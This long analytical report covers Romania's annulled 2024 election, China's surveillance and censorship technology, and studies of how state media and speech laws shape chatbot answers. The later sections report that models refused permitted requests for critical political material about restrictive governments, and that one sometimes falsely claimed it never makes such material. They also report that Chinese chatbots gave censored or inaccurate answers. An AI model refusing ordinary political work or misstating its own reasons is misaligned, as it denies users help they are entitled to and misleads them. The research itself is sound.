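In October 2026 prosecutors sent Peșchir to trial on 874 counts of corrupting voters, the Romanian offence of paying people to influence how they vote (Pușcaș (2026), in *Finanțatorul lui Călin Georgescu pe TikTok, trimis în judecată*). Transcripts in Mediafax's *Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026) show him offering money and methods for pushing pro-Georgescu streams up TikTok's rankings, and show that Georgescu and the campaign's coordinator heard about his role. This weakens the defence that Georgescu had nothing to do with a stranger's spending, but the judges did not have the transcripts in 2024, and no court has yet ruled on them.

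According to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026), prosecutors accuse Georgescu, a mercenary leader and 20 others of acting against the constitutional order. They say that after the court annulled the election, Georgescu and the mercenary leader discussed turning protests in Bucharest violent. Even a conviction on these charges would not show whether the November vote was fair.

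The European Commission opened an inquiry in December 2024 into whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election. In January 2026 it was still collecting facts, and two Romanian members of the European Parliament called its pace "unacceptably slow" (Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026)). In October it was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). As with X's feed, the Commission has announced no finding.

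### The arguments over the annulment

The court held that the campaign had violated voters' right to accurate information. According to *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025), the judges found that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage by misusing platform algorithms, posting unlabelled electoral material and hiding his funding. They also cited artificial intelligence, though neither the intelligence service's note on TikTok nor the ministry's describes any AI-generated material. The only AI that clearly mattered was the software that ranks TikTok's videos.

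The best argument for the court is that it could not wait for a proper investigation, which would take years, as it has. The run-off was two days away and would have produced a president with a five-year term. The judges also ordered a new election rather than declaring a winner.

Lasconi, who might have won the run-off, said the court was "trampling on democracy" (OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024)). Her criticism carries some weight because she was Georgescu's opponent. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" in a state under the rule of law. In November 2026 AUR, which has a stake in the matter, presented a report of more than 430 pages attacking the court (Antipa (2026), in *Raport AUR despre alegerile anulate*).

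Georgescu also complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which declared his application inadmissible in early 2025. The right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of the legislature, so the court did not decide whether the annulment was justified.

### The Venice Commission's standards

The Venice Commission is a body of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out when a court may cancel an election. The Commission declined to judge the Romanian case. The last column below applies its standards to what the Romanian court did.

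| Standard | The Romanian decision | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A court acts on its own initiative only in exceptional cases that the law clearly regulates | The court relied on its general duty to oversee presidential elections and did not mention the law on annulment at a candidate's request | Doubtful |
| Affected candidates can submit views and evidence | Georgescu complained that he had no chance to answer, and the ruling came two days after the notes became public | Apparently not |
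| Clearly established facts prove serious violations | There was good evidence of undeclared spending and weak evidence of a 25,000-account network | Partly |
| The court shows why the violations may have affected the outcome | The court asserted that the campaign had distorted the vote but gave no estimate | Weakly |
| The decision does not rest only on classified intelligence | The notes were public by then, but the data behind them were not | In form |

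The Venice Commission says that requiring proof of a changed result would set too high a hurdle for annulling an election. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second and third place, so almost any serious violation might have changed who reached the run-off. But the Commission lists Romania among the countries whose own law appears to require more than this, that a violation *probably* affected the result, and the court's reasoning falls well short of showing that.

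When Austria's constitutional court annulled the 2016 presidential run-off, the judges could compare the number of affected postal votes, about 78,000, with the winning margin of about 31,000. Judges cannot count how many votes were changed by persuasion, so the Venice Commission asks them to be especially open about their evidence and method in such cases.

It also separates a campaign's messages from its funding. It doubts that a candidate's messages alone could justify an annulment, since politicians routinely call each other's statements false. Online success is not illegal either. Undeclared funding can be a valid ground for annulment, and the Romanian court would have had a stronger case if it had relied on Peșchir's payments and left out its broader claims about misinformed voters.

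On Georgescu's exclusion, the report notes that most member states let a candidate whose violations caused an annulment run again, although a criminal conviction may disqualify him. The Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH concluded in *Venice Commission* that the annulment had violated several democratic standards. That is fair on procedure, but the Venice Commission also allows courts to weigh the danger of a foreign attack, and better proof that Russia directed the campaign would have strengthened the court's case.

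### Who decides that voters were misled

To correct a manipulated election, someone has to decide which influences on voters were illegitimate. In Romania, the intelligence services chose what to report, and the president chose what to publish. The annulment extended the president's own term and gave the governing parties a second chance at an election they had lost. None of this proves bad faith, and the governing parties' joint candidate came third in the rerun. But a government that wanted to overturn an unwelcome result could take the same steps, and the public would have just as little ability to check the intelligence.

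If no court could annul an election, though, a candidate could win with hidden money and keep the office. Acting before the vote does less damage than annulling it afterwards. On 20 November the electoral bureau ordered the removal of unlabelled posts promoting Georgescu, and two days later TikTok confirmed that it had blocked them in Romania. But the Romanian Intelligence Service found them still visible there on election day. If the order had worked, the judges would have had less reason to annul a vote in which two million people chose Georgescu.

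A rerun lets voters decide again, but their choice is limited if a candidate is excluded. Georgescu led the polls when the electoral bureau rejected his candidacy, so his exclusion may have affected who became president more than the annulment did. After losing in May 2025, Simion asked the Constitutional Court to annul that election too, alleging foreign interference and citing the December 2024 ruling as his model, but the judges unanimously refused.

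## China: how the state and technology firms build information control together

Chinese agencies publish many of their contracts and rules, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how the state and technology firms build the means of information control together. Chinese firms also sell some of the resulting products to governments that hold real elections. The Communist Party has governed China itself since 1949 without competitive national elections, so events there cannot show whether information control brings down a democracy.

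Chinese police forces give AI firms contracts and data, such as footage from street cameras, which the firms can use to improve products they sell to anyone. In Hungary, by contrast, the government paid friendly outlets through overpriced advertising. Companies that run chatbots and social networks in China have less to bargain with. They must censor to keep their permission to operate, so their relationship with the state is closer to obedience than to trade.

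### Police contracts and protests

Facial-recognition software matches faces in camera footage with identity records. Police can use it to find out who attended a protest, and people who know this may stay away from the next one. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether this technology reduces unrest in China and whether police demand makes the firms that supply it more innovative.

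They combined three sets of records. From international news reports, they took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched each to a prefecture, the administrative level below a province. The second set was a finance ministry database of almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of these, a police force or other security agency bought from a facial-recognition firm. In one contract, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The third set was the register where Chinese firms must record new software.

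Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had increased only slightly before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

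Showing that the AI worked is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to predict unrest. On days when unrest broke out somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether a given prefecture had unrest too. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. This gave each prefecture a predicted level of unrest that its police had not caused. They then compared how closely actual unrest followed the prediction in prefectures with more and less police AI.

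In prefectures where the police had an average amount of AI, a rise of one standard deviation in the unrest predicted from the weather was associated with a rise of 0.92 in actual unrest. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI than average, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter smaller. Where they had bought a lot of both AI and cameras, the weather's effect on unrest fell by more than half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference to that effect.

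### What the firms gained

The researchers then followed firms whose first government contract came from a security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, a 49 percent increase. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. Firms that won contracts from hospitals, schools or other non-security agencies in places with similar unrest gained less. Access to police data plausibly explains the difference, since footage that trains software to identify suspects in a crowd can also train it to count shoppers.

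The firms with security contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms with non-security contracts. But only about 1 percent of firms with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so this result depends on very few companies.

Economists have often argued that autocracy holds back innovation, because entrepreneurs fear that the ruler will seize their property and the ruler fears the changes entrepreneurs might bring. *AI-tocracy* describes a loop that could outweigh those fears. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the contracts give firms money and data that help them make better software, and the police can use that software against the next unrest. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for China's success in AI.

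The study measures the two halves of the loop separately. It finds that prefectures with more police AI have less unrest in bad conditions, and that firms with police contracts write more software. It does not test whether the software from those contracts suppressed unrest better than earlier software. The researchers infer that it did, and they are probably right.

Although the weather was random, the amount of AI in each prefecture was not, and a police force that buys AI may be better at suppressing protest for other reasons. Beraja and colleagues tested several of these and found that AI bought by non-security agencies did not weaken the effect of the weather, and neither did past unrest or the career incentives of local leaders. They could not test every explanation, such as whether the same police forces also recruited more informants. The main estimate is only borderline significant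 in some versions of the analysis. The unrest data come from news reports, so some of the apparent calm could be protests that the police kept out of the news. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently.

### How censorship enters a chatbot

The Chinese government leaves most online censorship to companies. They monitor and delete content on their own platforms, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can fine them or close them down if they do it badly. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes a dense web of administrative rules for AI in China, which has no single AI law like the European Union's.

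The main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, promotes separatism or harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC before the public can use it. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

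A technical standard from February 2024, known as TC260-003, turned these principles into a test. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a second set, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. To pass, a developer therefore has to teach the chatbot acceptable answers about politics, because a chatbot that avoids the subject altogether would fail.

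Developers can censor a language model by removing forbidden material from its training data, by post-training it, and by adding filters to the finished product. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found in manual tests that censorship could affect a single answer, a whole conversation or the user's account. When asked certain questions, Baidu's Ernie Bot suggested changing the topic and then erased the conversation.

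The CAC's specialists have audited chatbots to see how often they give appropriate answers to politically sensitive questions. The CAC also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. According to its own report, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and the security company 360 improved the software it uses to block politically sensitive and pornographic content.

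### Chinese and foreign models compared

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They repeated the set in up to 100 or more conversations with each model. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese.

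| Model | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | About 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | About 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | About 8% |
| Five American models (2023–2025) | 0–2.8% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The Chinese and American models differed clearly in how often they refused to answer, but not in how often they made errors, since two of the Chinese models were about as accurate as the American ones. Some errors were plainly convenient for the Chinese government. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another answer, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet according to law.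 A user who knows nothing about Liu may believe the wrong answer, whereas a refusal would at least have shown that the subject is sensitive.

Censorship can also affect harmless subjects. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

Training data probably doesn't fully explain the differences between the Chinese and American models. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of political material from the Chinese internet, but if that were the main cause, the same model should answer much more freely in English. The models did refuse less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology or different customers probably don't fully explain the refusals either, because the gap shrank considerably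 on 30 less sensitive questions. If either were the main cause, the Chinese models should have done just as badly on harmless questions.

ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models and was the only one tested in a version released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with the rules causing refusals, but it is only one model, and its university origins may have mattered more. Pan and Xu say that their comparison does not prove that the rules caused the refusals. The best evidence that they did comes from outside their data, in the published rules and the CAC's report of what it made companies change. The Chinese government has put its demands in writing, while a slanted answer from Grok does not show who wanted it.

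All nine models are now old, so the percentages describe 2023 to early 2025, not the chatbots people in China use today. The researchers also accessed the models through an interface for programmers, which may lack some of the filters in the public apps.

### Social media, policing and propaganda

Chatbots are a recent addition to a system that already used AI to censor social media. WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, three of China's largest platforms, use software that scans text, pictures and video as people post them and can block material before anyone else sees it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes this as a shift from deleting posts to suppressing them in advance. Some companies also sell censorship as a service, so a small firm that cannot afford its own censors can buy it from a larger one. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) analysed one such automated system, which a leading Chinese company developed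 and sells.

*The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian security think tank ASPI, covers the use of AI in policing, courts and prisons, and of language models to monitor public opinion in ethnic minority languages. This monitoring used to require officials who could read Uyghur or Tibetan, so cheap machine translation and analysis could extend it to people who were harder to watch before.

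There is less evidence on propaganda. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University published leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which described a system for profiling people and generating tailored posts, and referred to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied the claims. OpenAI, which competes with Chinese developers, has reported closing accounts that used ChatGPT to write pro-Beijing comments and articles, most of which attracted little attention. These reports show that people are trying to automate propaganda for China, but not that it has persuaded anyone.

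### The dictator's information problem

A ruler who frightens people into silence also makes it harder to find out what they think. AI that infers opinions from what people do online may not solve this problem, because it has to learn from the behaviour of the same frightened people.

The political scientist Eddie Yang studied how repression affects censorship software. The software learns to recognise forbidden criticism from examples, and it has few useful ones if people stop writing criticism or start writing it in code. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Yang scored ten million Weibo posts with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that the software became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political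 crises, when a government needs it most. More data did not easily solve the problem. Yang did not name the company, which is understandable but makes the work harder to check.

Yang also found that data from free countries made the censorship software more accurate, which partly solves the problem. People there write openly about subjects that people in China avoid, and *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) points out that a repressive government can train its AI on what they write. This probably works better for long-standing subjects, such as Tibet, than for a new protest in one Chinese city with its own slang. Language models may have reduced the problem further, because they learn from huge amounts of text, much of it uncensored, and can often recognise sarcasm or a new euphemism from a few examples. Yang was using the company's model by 2023, so his results may not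 hold for the software that censors can build now.

Facial recognition avoids most of the problem, because a frightened person's face is as easy to recognise as anyone else's. Fear distorts data on what people think much more than data on where they were, so Yang's results and those of Beraja and colleagues can both be right. A government with good cameras and poor opinion data could identify everyone at a protest it had failed to predict.

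Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that even good data would not let a government find its opponents in advance, because there are so few of them. They imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99 percent accurate, it will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, or 1 percent of the rest. Only one in a thousand of the people it flags will be a threat. The government can flag fewer innocent people by making the system less sensitive, but then it will miss some of the ten. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but the government would still have to accept more of one to get less of the other.

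The arithmetic is right, but it matters less if the police treat a flag as a reason to investigate rather than as proof. A list of 10,000 people is far easier to investigate than a population of a million. False alarms become a serious problem when the system punishes people automatically or when there are too few officers to check them. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps rulers identify known people, filter predictable content and sort leads for human investigators. They also think that people censor themselves because they believe the system sees everything, whether or not it does. That belief can be useful to a ruler, but it also makes people pretend to be loyal, so he knows even less about what they think.

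Officials also corrupt the data. During the pandemic, China gave each person a health code on their phone, and a red code could confine them to their home. In 2022, depositors in Henan Province who feared for their savings after a banking scandal planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their codes red to stop them from travelling. Leaders in Beijing could not tell from the number of red codes how many people were a health risk and how many were people Henan officials wanted to stop from protesting. In Hungary, pollsters friendly to Fidesz misled the party in a similar way without AI.

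In November 2022, protests against the lockdowns broke out in several Chinese cities. Many people held up blank sheets of paper, which gave text filters nothing to detect. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the movement had grown over months despite heavy online censorship and surveillance. On 7 December, the government relaxed most of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a failure of automated control. The protests show that AI does not make collective action impossible in China. But they may not have been decisive, because the lockdowns were also damaging the economy. The Party kept its power, and the authorities later detained or pressured some participants.

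Other governments still rely on force when surveillance fails. Iran, like Russia, has isolated its internet. It also installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code. The cameras did not prevent a nationwide uprising in January 2026, which the government put down with live ammunition.

### Who buys surveillance AI, and what happens afterwards

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 export deals made between 2008 and 2021, mostly for facial recognition and "smart city" systems. China had the most deals, with 250, and the United States had 215. Chinese firms sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and American firms sold to 57.

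About half of China's surveillance AI deals were with mature democracies. But compared with China's trade in other advanced technologies, its surveillance AI was about 22 percentage points more likely to go to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such pattern. Chinese aid did not explain the difference, and neither did the decision of three American companies to restrict their own sales, because the pattern predated the first of these restrictions, in 2018. However, the data come largely from company announcements, and firms may not announce sales that would embarrass them.

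Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest made a purchase in the same year 7 to 10 percentage points more likely. The researchers found no similar increase in mature democracies, in purchases of American AI or in imports of other advanced Chinese technology. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, which suggests that these governments were buying whatever might help them keep control.

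It is harder to establish whether buying the technology makes countries less free. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell more between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. The measure includes whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether the vote was peaceful. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the AI caused the fall. A government that wants tighter control may both buy cameras and harass the opposition, and it might have harassed the opposition even without the cameras.

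Two other comparisons support this caution. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems had no clear decline in their elections. When autocracies and weak democracies bought American systems during unrest, the estimated decline was about as large as with Chinese systems, though much less certain. The effect seems to depend more on the buyer's intentions than on which country the seller comes from.

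The researchers also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that had bought more than the median amount of AI during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had bought less. This is weak evidence because the numbers are so small. If two more of the heavy buyers had democratised, the gap would have shrunk by more than half.

The deals in this study predate modern chatbots. ASPI's report also covers Chinese systems used to monitor public opinion in countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of foreign infrastructure projects. Language models from China can spread without any government buying them, because developers abroad can build products on them. Pan and Xu mention GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists based on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. People complained that this might bring Chinese censorship into a scientific tool.

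## How state-controlled media and speech laws reach chatbots worldwide

American chatbots can also reflect what foreign governments want people to hear, although those governments neither own nor license them. A model can learn from text that a government wrote or selected. Its developer can make it avoid subjects that are risky or illegal in some countries, either to obey the law or to stay out of trouble. A government can also ask the developer to change the model's answers. Outside China, there is good evidence that models pick up a slant from their training data, some evidence that developers make them avoid subjects out of caution, and very little evidence that governments directly demand changes.

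### State-coordinated text in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) uses six studies to trace how government text gets into chatbots. The researchers focused on China because its government scripts a lot of news and the scripts can be identified. They combined about 530,000 newspaper articles they had traced to government scripts with about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought.

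In the first study, the researchers looked for the state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web text, because AI companies do not disclose their training data. CulturaX comes from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use. The researchers broke each of CulturaX's 189 million Chinese documents into five-word sequences and measured how many overlapped with the articles. They counted a similarity of 0.2 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a match. Two assistants checked a sample of pairs just above that threshold. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

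About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Most matches shared passages with a state-coordinated article rather than reprinting it whole, and only 12 percent came from a known government or news site. The government's wording had spread to ordinary websites, so a developer could not remove it just by blocking official sources.

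The 1.64 percent is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This comparison is a little unfair because it counts state-coordinated media text copied anywhere on the web, but only counts Wikipedia text on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, they still found 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated media as for Wikipedia.

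The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and asked it to continue, counting both exact and near copies as matches. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the material, but it does not show that the material affected their answers to political questions.

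The researchers have since repeated some of the studies on newer models. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, complete more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without commenting on it.

### What scripted news does to a model

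In the third study, the researchers themselves trained a model on the material. They chose Llama 2, a small model that Meta had released for anyone to modify, because its training data included very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third on general Chinese web text without the state-coordinated material. They then used English examples to train all the copies to answer questions.

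GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model. The copy retrained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80 percent of the time. The original model said China was an autocracy, but the copy retrained on 64,000 articles called it a democratic country that "fully reflects people's democracy".

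The other two copies also became more favourable, though less so. Some of the change therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, and the scripts added to it. The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

This model saw the scripted news last, and text seen late in training tends to affect a model more. A commercial model sees such text mixed with trillions of other words. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* advises caution about this result. The result shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT's.

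The effect was strongest in Chinese, and it was stronger in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than in languages with a different script. If state-coordinated media has affected commercial models in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested this prediction. In November 2023 the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from which language. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

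The researchers then tested more systems in the spring of 2024, using language models as judges. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but none showed a clear pattern for Britain or the United States, so Chinese text apparently does not make a model more positive about governments in general.

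The fifth study used questions that real people had asked, taken from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The results were similar. In the ChatGPT conversations, half of the Chinese-language political requests were for help writing something, such as a school essay or a work document, and only 30 percent were for information or an opinion. A slanted answer may therefore reach people other than the user who asked for it.

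All these models are now outdated. *Model Audit* repeats the comparison on nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. These were current when the paper came out, but developers have released newer models since. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The new percentages are not strictly comparable with the old ones, because the researchers now leave out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent of the questions.

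A model whose answers differ little between languages can still be biased. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, favoured China more in Chinese than in English only 59 percent of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was by far the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

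OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the Chinese speakers most likely to read the chatbots' answers live elsewhere, often in democracies, or get around the restrictions.

### Thirty-seven countries, and other explanations

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers, so that each country's own media would supply much of the text in that language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. According to *Cross-National Audit*, newer models show the same pattern.

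In the countries with the freest press, such as Denmark and Norway, the models' answers about the government were about as favourable in the national language as in English, or less so. This counts against the explanation that people simply write more warmly about their country in their own language. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China instead, which suggests that the models were not simply more positive in certain languages. The pattern remained when the researchers used Spanish instead of English as the baseline, and for three of the four models when they used Chinese.

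These checks make it unlikely that ordinary differences between languages explain the whole pattern, but other explanations remain possible. Countries with little press freedom are often poorer, and some have little text online. Developers also test their models most thoroughly in English, so a slant in Turkmen may remain because nobody noticed it. In the newer results, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions. If it refused most often when asked about the most repressive governments, leaving out those refusals could distort its results.

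Waight and colleagues accept that no single study proves their case, but argue that training data explains all six results better than any rival explanation. This is persuasive for China, where they found state-controlled media text in training data, showed that models had memorised it, and used it to change a model's answers. For the 37 countries in the sixth study, which do not include China, they have only a correlation.

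A smaller study in their supplement looks at vaccine schedules, which differ between countries. Its results support the general mechanism, suggesting that official health advice in a language also influences what models say in that language. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to have the most influence when they publish a lot, repeat the same wording and write in a language that few people elsewhere use.

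State media also have an advantage because they are usually free to read. Many independent newspapers need subscribers, so they put their articles behind paywalls, and some have sued AI companies for using their work. These paywalls and lawsuits make it harder for developers to train models on independent journalism.

This could matter in countries that still hold competitive elections. A government whose allies own most of the news in a small language may also influence chatbots in that language, without paying or threatening an AI company. The 37 countries include Hungary and Turkey, but the study did not test whether answers in Hungarian or Turkish changed as their governments took over the media.

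### Which governments models refuse to criticise

A second study, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), tested ten models from six companies. All its questions were in English, so language cannot explain the results. The Board is a group of experts that makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through a trust that Meta does not control, and one of the ten models was Meta's.

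The Board chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026 it sent each model seven kinds of request about four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and repeated each request five times. Two of the seven kinds were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The Board queried the models from Australia through APIs, with the cloud providers' optional filters turned off.

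On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests for critical material about the permissive jurisdictions and 34 percent about the restrictive ones. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, points out that the rate for China was 45 percent. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
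| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls "Claude Sonnet 4", made all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its responses sometimes included the false claim that it never made such material about any political leader. The Board warns that models' stated reasons for refusing are not reliable explanations of their behaviour.

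Local law only roughly predicts refusals. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every requested flyer against Erdoğan. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive jurisdictions. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China.

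The Board suggests that demonstrators in Brisbane might find it harder to get help with a flyer against the Chinese government than against another government. Its test does not quite show this, because the flyer request did not indicate that the user was in Australia. It began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the jurisdiction. If a model treated the user as someone about to hand out flyers in Beijing, the risk to that person was a reason to refuse. The limerick request did not mention a protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer request.

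The test was also small, with ten jurisdictions and two kinds of critical request, so the estimated effect is very uncertain. After adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive jurisdictions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.7 to 27. Ordinary users may get different results, because consumer apps add their own instructions and filters.

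### What the models said when they gave an opinion

Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The models refused 41 percent of these requests for both groups of jurisdictions. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in the permissive jurisdictions, often citing democratic values. But they were more likely to say people had no good reasons to protest against the authorities in the restrictive ones.

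The second result may mostly reflect concern about danger rather than sympathy for repressive governments. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in the restrictive jurisdictions, 57 percent mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of the 145 such answers for the permissive ones. A user who asked whether a protest was justified could still get the impression that it was not.

A few models that rarely refused strongly influenced these averages. Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models account for most of the difference on protests. DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable opinion of the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its 56. But DeepSeek-R1 gave a favourable opinion of the Turkish authorities in only 2 percent of its answers about them.

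### Inherited data, caution or government demands

The Board could not determine why the models refused. Developers' choices seem to matter, since some models almost always answered requests for opinions and others rarely did, wherever the leader was from. The difference between Google's two models also suggests this. If Google had decided to obey Thai law everywhere, or had promised a government to do so, it would presumably have applied the rule to both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The difference looks more like a side effect of how Google trained each model to avoid harm.

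Training data may contribute even when it contains no propaganda. A model trained on accurate news reports of Thais imprisoned for insulting the king may learn that such insults are dangerous, and a developer who rewards caution may reinforce this. The repressive law would then affect users abroad without anyone intending it. Suzor, writing as a member of the Board in *An Export We Don't Want*, says that inadequate checks by companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could explain many of the results.

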